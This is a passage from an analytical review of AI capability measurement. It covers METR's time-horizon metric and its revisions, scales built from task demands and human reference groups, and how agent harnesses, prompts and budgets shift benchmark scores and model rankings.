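For 80% success, t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

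The measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. The figures below for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo's post, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The figures for all three models use METR's original tasks.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | – | – | 32% |
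| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |

Ord's model could still hold for each separate task, because mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length flattens the overall success curve. Suppose a model's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is then 50% at about 97 minutes and 80% at about 20 minutes, so its 80% time horizon is about 21% of its 50% horizon.

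Failure seems to depend more on what a task demands than on bad luck during a run. If every run were an independent draw from METR's fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs on the same task would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

The differences between the three models may be partly noise. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier finding from METR that curves with the same b for every model generally predict results on unseen tasks better than curves with a separate b for each. With a shared b, the 80% horizon would be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model.

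### One method, three sets of tasks

METR's first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, ranging from single actions that take seconds to research projects that take a working day. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks that determined the results took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the suite had fewer and fewer tasks that the best models couldn't do.

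In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had timed only five of those 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but most of the changes in the estimates came from the changes to the tasks and chance.

| Model | Horizon on the first suite | Horizon on version 1.1 | Change |
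|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 on the first suite and 59 times on the second. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the first suite and 131 on the second. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes the quantity it estimates, although both versions report it in minutes.

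Horizons also changed without any new tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293 and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, from about 870 to 719.

Even version 1.1 soon had too few hard tasks. If a model solves nearly everything, its success rate hardly falls over the range of task lengths tested, so curves with very different horizons fit the results equally well. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

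METR then built much longer tasks. Using these, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months. The appendices cover the human timings, checks on the horizons and a further method called MCI modelling.

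The 27-hour figure and Opus 4.6's 719 minutes come from different task suites, so dividing one by the other does not show that models have improved 2.25-fold since February. Even the much smaller change to version 1.1 shifted GPT-5's time horizon by 55%.

METR also tested models on tasks that need judgment and that a program can't easily mark. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to work with checkable answers.

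### Is twice the horizon twice the capability?

Minutes of human work form a ratio scale, so a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour one. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes, would be about 2.5 times as capable as Opus 4.5, at 293. That single version update would also have added more capability (426 minutes) than all earlier progress in AI (293 minutes).

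That conclusion is hard to believe, and only partly because the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide. Whenever a quantity doubles, it gains as much as it had gained in all the time before, so anyone who treats the horizon as an amount of capability has to accept a similar conclusion at every doubling.

On a logarithmic scale, the same step looks modest. Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, which is about 13 doublings above GPT-2, the 2019 model with a horizon of two seconds. One good reason to prefer this scale is that human working time seems to grow exponentially with difficulty. Someone who knows the multiplication tables can recall a product in a second, but might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem from a doctoral exam. Few people would conclude that a doctoral student is a million times better at mathematics. Psychologists who study response times on tests also commonly use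 models in which ability and difficulty multiply the time instead of adding to it.

Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time people need, starting from one minute at step 0. A model that advances steadily from step 5 to step 6 and then step 7 has horizons of 32, 64 and 128 minutes. Its horizon grows exponentially although its ability rises by equal steps. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, which fits this pattern.

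The opposing argument is that employers pay for time. At $150 an hour, a four-hour task costs $600 in wages and a two-hour task costs $300, so a model that can take on tasks twice as long can replace twice as much paid work per task. This is a reasonable case for using ratios of minutes to compare the wage costs of tasks, but not the total economic value of models, which also depends on how many such tasks exist and what it costs to check the half that fail.

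METR has since tried comparing AI and human work directly in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested this on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human work. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Money is a more useful measure than minutes for an employer's decision, but METR considers the estimate of human cost very uncertain.

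### Equal multiples are not always equal steps

If the logarithm of the horizon were an interval scale of ability, every tenfold increase in the horizon would represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AI systems and the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. METR's formula assumes that the relationship is linear in the logarithm of human time.

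The line was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with abilities estimated from a version of the Rasch model. After rescaling, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons fit the abilities better than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's straight line apparently smooths over the flat stretch. This makes the published figures less accurate as horizons for models in the 2-to-30-minute range, but a good scale for the log-odds of solving METR's tasks.

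In other fields, the time a task takes humans may not predict at all how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time predicted success poorly on video-understanding tasks, and a later study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. A 50% horizon can still be calculated in these cases in principle, but the curve relating success rate to human time is so flat that small changes in success would move the horizon by hours.

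### Whose hours?

METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for failed attempts and uncertainty in the timings. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Opus 4.5's anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

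One would expect this if the errors multiply all times by the same factor. Replacing METR's testers with people who work twice as fast would halve every horizon, but the ratios between models would stay the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look too short. If typical people's times rose as the 1.1th power of the recorded times, a 3.6-month doubling time would really be about 3.3 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

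Even with perfect timings, the tasks would be unrealistic. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely limit resources or punish mistakes. He also calls the human sample small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR acknowledges much of the criticism about realism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

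Data from inside AI companies support Witkin's point about realism but not his conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Extending a METR-style curve through the October figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 2.2 hours. The same rough calculation gives about 50 minutes for March, so this horizon doubled in about five months. The agents improved rapidly on real work, but from a much lower level than on METR's tasks.

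Some of the difference arises because METR times testers who know as little about a project as a new contractor would. People familiar with the work can be up to ten times faster, so a gap of about twelvefold between 2.2 and 27 hours is not very surprising. The gap at 80% success is larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and 9 minutes for Google. The horizons he derives from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

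The 80% gap may be wider because success rates vary between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Mixing tasks with such different success rates lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, as in the example with two half-lives.

### Converting Epoch's index into hours

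Naam calculates benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. A gain of 20 points, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would therefore multiply the horizon by about 16.

Under this conversion, equal yearly gains on the index multiply the horizon by the same factor each year, so AI progress can appear as a straight line on a chart of the index and as an exponential curve on a chart of the horizon.

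The conversion is much less precise for a single model than for the overall trend. If it had an R² of 0.85 across models whose horizons had a standard deviation of three doublings, the remaining error would be about 1.2 doublings, so a model with a predicted horizon of 10 hours could easily have an actual horizon of 4.5 or 22 hours. A good fit among tested models also doesn't show that five points will still mean a doubling above their range. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate assumes the relationship continues into a range where version 1.1 had almost no tasks.

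### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both Epoch's index and METR's horizons rise faster from 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to four measures and checked how well each trend predicted later results. The index, the logarithm of the horizon and a scale built from mathematics tests all accelerated. The best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

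The agreement between the index and the horizons could come from a shared flaw, because both combine easier tests with harder ones. The easiest quarter of the tasks in version 1.1 are mostly single short actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs with many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a single-step task rises by the same 5 percentage points, but its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on each step would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and started on the long ones. The share of METR's tasks that the best models solve did start to climb faster at about 25%, close to where the short tasks end.

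Epoch's index also combines older and newer benchmarks. Those released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and they focus more on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which developers train reasoning models to do. The index's formula corrects for the steeper slopes if all benchmarks follow the same basic curve. METR's formula can't, because it has a slope for each model but not for each task.

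Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates allow for the flat stretch and still follow almost the same path as METR's horizons. This rules out the version of the explanation in which the acceleration is just a product of measuring difficulty in human minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian also assume a single slope for all tasks, so a difference in slope between short and long tasks could still distort the trend.

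WeirdML shows no acceleration, which is consistent with both accounts. The critics would predict this because WeirdML is a single benchmark with no join. But Epoch AI points out that it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change of pace.

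The acceleration on mathematics and programming tests is probably real, though perhaps smaller than Epoch's two-to-threefold estimate. Changing METR's tasks altered the measured pace of progress since 2023 by only about a quarter, and the mathematics scale still accelerated after Epoch fitted a separate slope to every question. But joining different kinds of test could also have affected that scale, because only one of its main tests dates from before 2024. Testing old and new models on a single family of tasks, such as the same software jobs cut to many different lengths, would give better evidence, because any acceleration couldn't then come from joining different kinds of test.

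## Scales built from task demands and human reference groups

METR places a task on its scale by measuring how long people take to do it. Other researchers rate a task's demands, such as how much logic or background knowledge it needs, before any model attempts it. A model's score is then the level of demand it can handle, and that level shouldn't depend on which questions are in the test.

### Capability as a breaking point

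Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) offer a philosophical basis for this approach in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They argue that a capability is a disposition, a stable property defined by what something would do under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass sitting safely on a shelf is still fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, and testers can measure its fragility by finding the force that breaks it. Similarly, they could measure a model's arithmetic ability by making the sums harder and recording how its success rate falls.

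Voudouris and colleagues use an analogy to explain the weakness of average scores on fixed tests. Somebody with no theory of heat dips eight makeshift indicators into a cup of tea, including a piece of chocolate, a hand and some marked tubes of unknown liquids. Five of them react, so the person reports that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would set off more indicators, so the number is related to temperature. But other indicators would give another number, and nobody could use it to predict whether the tea would melt butter. A score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark likewise depends on which questions were chosen, and nobody could use it to predict whether the model would solve a particular new problem.

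Their alternative has four steps. Testers first define the system, because a model with a safety filter is a different system from the same model without one. They then propose which features make the tasks hard, find a way to measure those features without looking at any model's results, and vary them while recording how often the system succeeds. For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the number of digits and how complicated the carrying is. Testers measure propensities the same way, using incentives in place of task demands.

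The third step rules out most uses of item response theory on AI, because they infer a question's difficulty from how many models fail it. If the Rasch model fits, the gap between two models doesn't depend on which others are tested, so Voudouris and colleagues go too far when they object that such difficulties change with the set of models. They object more convincingly that a difficulty inferred from failures doesn't explain what makes a question hard, so it can't be used to place a question on the scale before any model has tried it.

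The analogy with glass is imperfect because force is a single quantity, whereas an arithmetic problem has several demands, such as the number of digits and the number of steps. A model might fail at twelve digits in a one-step sum and at six digits in a five-step sum, so its limit depends on the combination of demands. If each of two models can solve some combinations that the other can't, neither is simply better at arithmetic.

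Voudouris and colleagues also hope to estimate how a model would perform on tasks too dangerous to test, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. Testers would measure the model on harmless tasks, fit a curve relating its performance to the tasks' demands, and extend that curve to the dangerous tasks. This requires demands that harmless and dangerous tasks share, which the researchers call the main scientific challenge. It also requires the right curve, because curves that agree within the tested range can diverge outside it.

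### Eighteen demand scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues applied a version of this idea in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which describes levels of one demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. These last two factors can make a question harder without requiring more ability.

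In one puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way, so questions from different benchmarks are on the same scales.

The researchers then plot a model's success against each demand. For knowledge of natural science, they keep only questions on which no other demand has a higher level, which leaves about 3,800. They calculate the success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it is 4.3.

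Llama answered 62% of those questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because the fit doesn't give a level more weight for having more questions. This advantage over an average comes from the method and would exist even if the ratings were poor. A stricter check would be to add level-5 questions from a new source and see whether Llama's success rate at that level stayed the same.

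The 18 abilities can explain scores that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the harder version of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning is 4.5. A typical GSM8K question rates 2 on that scale, while typical questions from the harder OlymMATH rate around 4, and even 5 on some scales. The model also scored slightly lower on the science benchmark GPQA (59.1%) than on the easier version of OlymMATH (61.8%). GPQA demands less reasoning, but the model did worse on it because it also requires scientific knowledge.

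The method does not vary one demand at a time. At level 2 of natural science, the other demands can be at most 2, but at level 5 they can all be 5. A fall in success along the curve may therefore come partly from the other demands. Zhou and colleagues accepted this because very few questions involve only one demand.

The top of the scale is also uncertain. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, already answered 84% of all the questions correctly, and there are few good questions at level 5 or above. To fit the curves, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half the total weight. If a model solves more than half of the level-5 questions, its estimated ability lies beyond the data and depends partly on that point.

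### Predicting success on new questions

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions the model would get right. The program used only the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They reported the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

The average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from tasks the program saw in training, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the full text of the questions matched the ratings on familiar tasks, with 0.84, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. Using a model's average score as the prediction gives an AUC of 0.5, because the prediction is the same for every question.

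This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty, but it doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' claim that the abilities lie on a ratio scale. Their prediction program was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that test conditions such as whether the demand for logic is above 3. If levels 0 to 5 were replaced with their squares, the trees could test equivalent conditions and make the same predictions. The predictions therefore use only the order of the levels, and they don't use the ability estimates at all.

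Some of the other findings depend on the type of scale. For example, Zhou and colleagues report that making the largest models larger brings diminishing gains in ability. That conclusion follows only if the step from level 3 to level 4 equals the step from level 4 to level 5.

### Levels tied to the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to give all the scales a common unit. They define a question's level by p, the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

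L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, one person in 10 would solve a level-1 question, one in 100 a level-2 question and one in 100,000 a level-5 question.

As a measure of rarity, this is a ratio scale. Zero means that everyone succeeds, and changing the base multiplies every level by the same number. If success on one question were independent of success on another, levels would also add. One person in 100 would solve both of two level-1 questions, so the pair would be level 2. In practice, people who solve one hard question are more likely to solve the next, so the pair's level would be lower.

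A model with an ability of 3 has an even chance of solving a question that one person in 1,000 can solve. This doesn't mean it outperforms 999 people in 1,000, because different people may solve different questions. In that case, the model may be better than anyone at the whole set, but if the same few experts solve all the questions, it is worse than those experts.

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population. The available results come from narrower groups, such as 15-year-olds in the international PISA tests, British adults aged 40 to 69, and a mostly American online sample who took the ICAR reasoning puzzles. Romero and colleagues therefore give language models each question, a description of the people who took it and their success rate, such as 19% for a PISA question about a man's walking speed. They ask the models to estimate what share of the world's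 population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health.

To check the method, the researchers gave five language models a subgroup's success rate and asked them to estimate the full sample's rate, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while copying the subgroup's rate would have been off by about 7. On TIMSS, school mathematics and science tests used in dozens of countries, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, and copying would have been off by about 13.

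The language models' estimates were useful for the puzzles but not for the school tests. On TIMSS, their estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the real results for a group of countries that included the United States and England, but at only 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt. Extrapolating from a test sample to all of humanity goes further, and no data exist to check it.

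Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated shares with the rubric levels. The fitted bases differ widely between demands, though they would be the same if the rubrics had a common unit.

| Demand | Fitted base | Drop in the share of people who succeed, from level 2 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (time needed) | 32 | About 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | About 300-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45-fold |
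| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6-fold |

A two-level lead in attention is therefore a much larger difference, in human terms, than a two-level lead in quantitative reasoning. Abilities on the original scales shouldn't be compared across demands without a conversion, and the fitted bases are too rough to provide a reliable one because each comes from a straight line through at most five averages. For modelling other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, probably because there were too few questions.

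### Difficulty set by language models

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes a test in which language models, rather than people, set the difficulty. The test-taker must continue a sequence. For example, "H, H, L, B, B, C" continues with "N, O, F, N, N", because the letters are the initials of the chemical elements in order. The test leaves out sequences with two equally simple continuations. "A, b, b, c, c" could continue with c, if the third letter appears three times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice.

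Difficulty depends on how much help a small reference model needs to continue the sequence. Another model suggests hints, such as "chemical elements", and each hint that works has a cost in bits:

cost = −log₂(probability of the hint) + log₂(number of tokens generated)

The reference model assigns a probability to the hint's text, given the sequence. A hint with a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits, and 1,024 tokens of reasoning add 10, for a total of 30. The sequence's difficulty is the lowest total found. Each extra bit doubles the work of a search that tries likely hints first. This figure is an upper limit, because a better hint could still be found.

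Of the 151 sequences the system generated, 51 passed all the checks. The last check was whether Qwen3-14B, the main reference model, could complete the sequence with or without a hint. Hernández-Orallo tested 12 other models on those 51, and their success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A model's ability is again the difficulty at which it has an even chance of success. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with that of the Epoch Capabilities Index across ten models. The hardest sequences reached 380 bits, well above the roughly 160 at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an even chance, so a weak model can be used to set questions that are too hard for a strong one.

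Hernández-Orallo also checked whether bits form a ratio scale or only an interval scale. If bits have a true zero, changing the reference model should multiply every ability by the same number without adding a constant. Temperatures convert this way between Kelvin and Rankine, which both start at absolute zero, so a Rankine temperature is always 1.8 times the Kelvin one. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also requires adding a constant. With the weaker Qwen3-8B as the reference, abilities were about 1.46 times as high. Across three reference models, the added constants were between −3 and 7 bits, and none was clearly different from zero.

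This is reasonable evidence of a shared zero, but it doesn't show that the bits are evenly spaced. If one set of abilities is 1.46 times another, their squares are also proportional, with a factor of about 2.1, so the check would support squared bits equally well.

The theory of search favours measuring ability in bits rather than squared bits, but it doesn't settle whether to compare models by their bits or by the amount of searching those bits represent. Sol's ability of about 160 bits is 1.8 times Claude Haiku 4.5's 87 bits, but the 73 extra bits would also mean about 10²² times as much searching. Neither number is clearly the ratio of the two models' capabilities. A similar choice arises between minutes and doublings for METR's time horizon.

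### Do human scales fit machines?

Tests of human ability rely on patterns that psychologists found by testing people. For example, people who are good at number puzzles tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning too. The same connection may not hold in a machine. Romero and colleagues mention early tests in which language models seemed almost as good as humans at inferring what people believe. Follow-up work found that this success was brittle and suggested that the models relied on shallow shortcuts. Such a test lacks measurement invariance between people and machines.

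Romero and colleagues could reply that they use human results only to set the unit, which they compare to adopting the average human foot as a unit and measuring other objects with it. On this view, a model's level means only that it has an even chance on questions that a certain share of people can solve. This justifies the number but not the scale's name, because a model with an ability of 4 in "modelling other minds" may solve half of the questions rated 4 by remembering similar puzzles. Comparing familiar and unusual versions of a question would help to detect this, and the rubric for unusualness makes such comparisons easier. But Zhou and colleagues' curves for modelling other minds rest on only about 300 questions.

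A second objection is that people and machines may find different questions hard. Reciting an obscure poem is nearly impossible for most people but may be easy for a model trained on the text. If the order of difficulty differs too much, the share of people who can solve a question won't predict whether a model can. Romero and colleagues respond that human and machine errors are correlated when researchers find a good measure of difficulty, as earlier work on addition and anagrams showed. This holds for some kinds of task, but METR found that human working time poorly predicted models' success at understanding videos.

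This objection applies less to the rubrics because they rate a question's content, not how many people fail it. Models also succeed less often as the rated demands rise, although their success rate changes fairly little with the demand for social science knowledge. Still, people chose which demands to include. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture, partly because people have to be able to understand it.

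Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. Hernández-Orallo gave 28 sequences to two reference models, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Each model's own difficulty values predicted its failures better than the other's values, clearly for Qwen and slightly for Phi. The two sets of values predicted the failures of the 12 other models about equally well. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few sequences, but the effect is a good reason not to score a reference model on its own test.

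### Errors in the ratings

Automated ratings add their own errors. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with a consensus of five people and found an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would produce. The five people's agreement with each other, before they discussed their ratings, averaged 0.83. If the index is defined in the usual way, an agreement of 0.86 still allows a typical gap of nearly one level between GPT-4o and the consensus on a six-level scale.

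Random rating errors flatten the curves. Suppose a model solves every question up to level 3 and none above it, and each level has the same number of questions. If a quarter of the questions at each level are rated one level too high and another quarter one level too low, the success rate appears to be 75% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. The 50% point doesn't move, but success appears to decline gradually instead of dropping from 100% to 0% between levels 3 and 4.

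A consistent error in GPT-4o's ratings does less harm than one that affects only some topics. If GPT-4o rated every question half a level too high, every model's estimated ability would also be half a level too high, and predictions for new questions would still work as long as GPT-4o rated those too. An error in only some topics would favour models that are strong in those topics.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict, with an AUC of 0.88. They were also the easiest to predict with the two methods that used no ratings, so the reason is probably not that GPT-4o's ratings suit it better than they suit other models.

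Zhou and colleagues expect the predictions to improve as language models become better raters. But a new rater would give some old questions different levels, which would change the ability scores of models that nobody had retested. Researchers would have to rate the old questions again before comparing new models with old ones.

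## One model tested under different conditions

The same model can score differently if the prompt, harness, budget, number of attempts, version of the questions or ratings of the questions change. These effects are often larger than the gaps between rival models. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, a Japanese news report. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) says that papers report gains of 2 to 4 percentage points as meaningful advances.

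### The harness

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000. They tried two harnesses on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites. OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct and Anthropic's with Browser-Use, so a leaderboard that used only one harness would favour one company's models. Costs varied even more than accuracy. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to run and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, though their accuracies were only two points apart.

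*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired each of five models with each of four harnesses on three benchmarks. Here are the results for two of the models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 7.9 points |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 points |
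| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 points |

With one scored run per task, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 9 points, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could be due to chance. But the gap shifts by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, which is about three times the standard error of that shift. The harness therefore almost certainly affected the two models differently.

Li and colleagues traced many of the differences to how each harness handles errors. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, and it stopped 55 runs for this reason. In 48 of those, the model Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete edit.

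A model with a clear lead is more likely to stay ahead when the harness changes. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data. Changing the harness moved the scores of nine models by 5.0 to 9.5 points and that of the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, by 39.2. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with six of the seven harnesses, but five different models came second across those six. Each model attempted each task only once, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank.

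Evidence conflicts on whether stronger models depend less on the harness. Yao and colleagues found that higher-scoring models varied less across harnesses. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted the same result before testing five models with three harnesses on general assistant tasks, but didn't find it. On the harder tasks, accuracy varied between harnesses by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure excludes attempts that a software bug may have spoiled, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. The harness where Opus scored lowest also had different web tools from the other two, so the gap doesn't come only from how the harnesses organise the work.

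*BankerToolBench* (2026) reports that the choice among three harnesses made only a modest difference to how well two models did investment banking tasks, but a large difference to how long they took.

The harness can also affect scores for good conduct. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's conduct rules, with 156 cases for each of five harnesses. One Qwen model ranked first of the four, with 93.6% compliance, in a harness that included a reviewer, but last, with 82.1%, when it could reach the rules only by searching for them. The margins of error of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

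### Ranking models and ranking systems

These results raise the question of whether a leaderboard ranks models or systems (models together with their harnesses). *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a ranking would hold up under newly sampled test conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine benchmarks when ranking systems on new tasks, but between 0.15 and 0.84 when ranking models on new tasks and new harnesses.

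In simplified notation, their formula for ranking models is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

- M is the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models.
- T is the variance from models suiting some tasks better than others, and t is the number of tasks.
- H is the variance from models suiting some harnesses better than others, and h is the number of harnesses.
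- E is the remaining variance.

As the number of tasks grows, T/t and E/(t × h) shrink towards zero, but H/h stays the same. If H equals M and there are two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

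*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether a small selection of tasks puts agents in the same order as the full benchmark, and reports stable rankings across 33 harnesses. This does not contradict the point above, because each agent kept its own harness and the study therefore ranked systems. Hardy and colleagues also found rankings of systems reliable.

### Prompts and budgets

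Instructions can change a score even when the tools stay the same. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that the instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, which held back answers even after finding the right information. The benchmark therefore measures caution as well as research skill.

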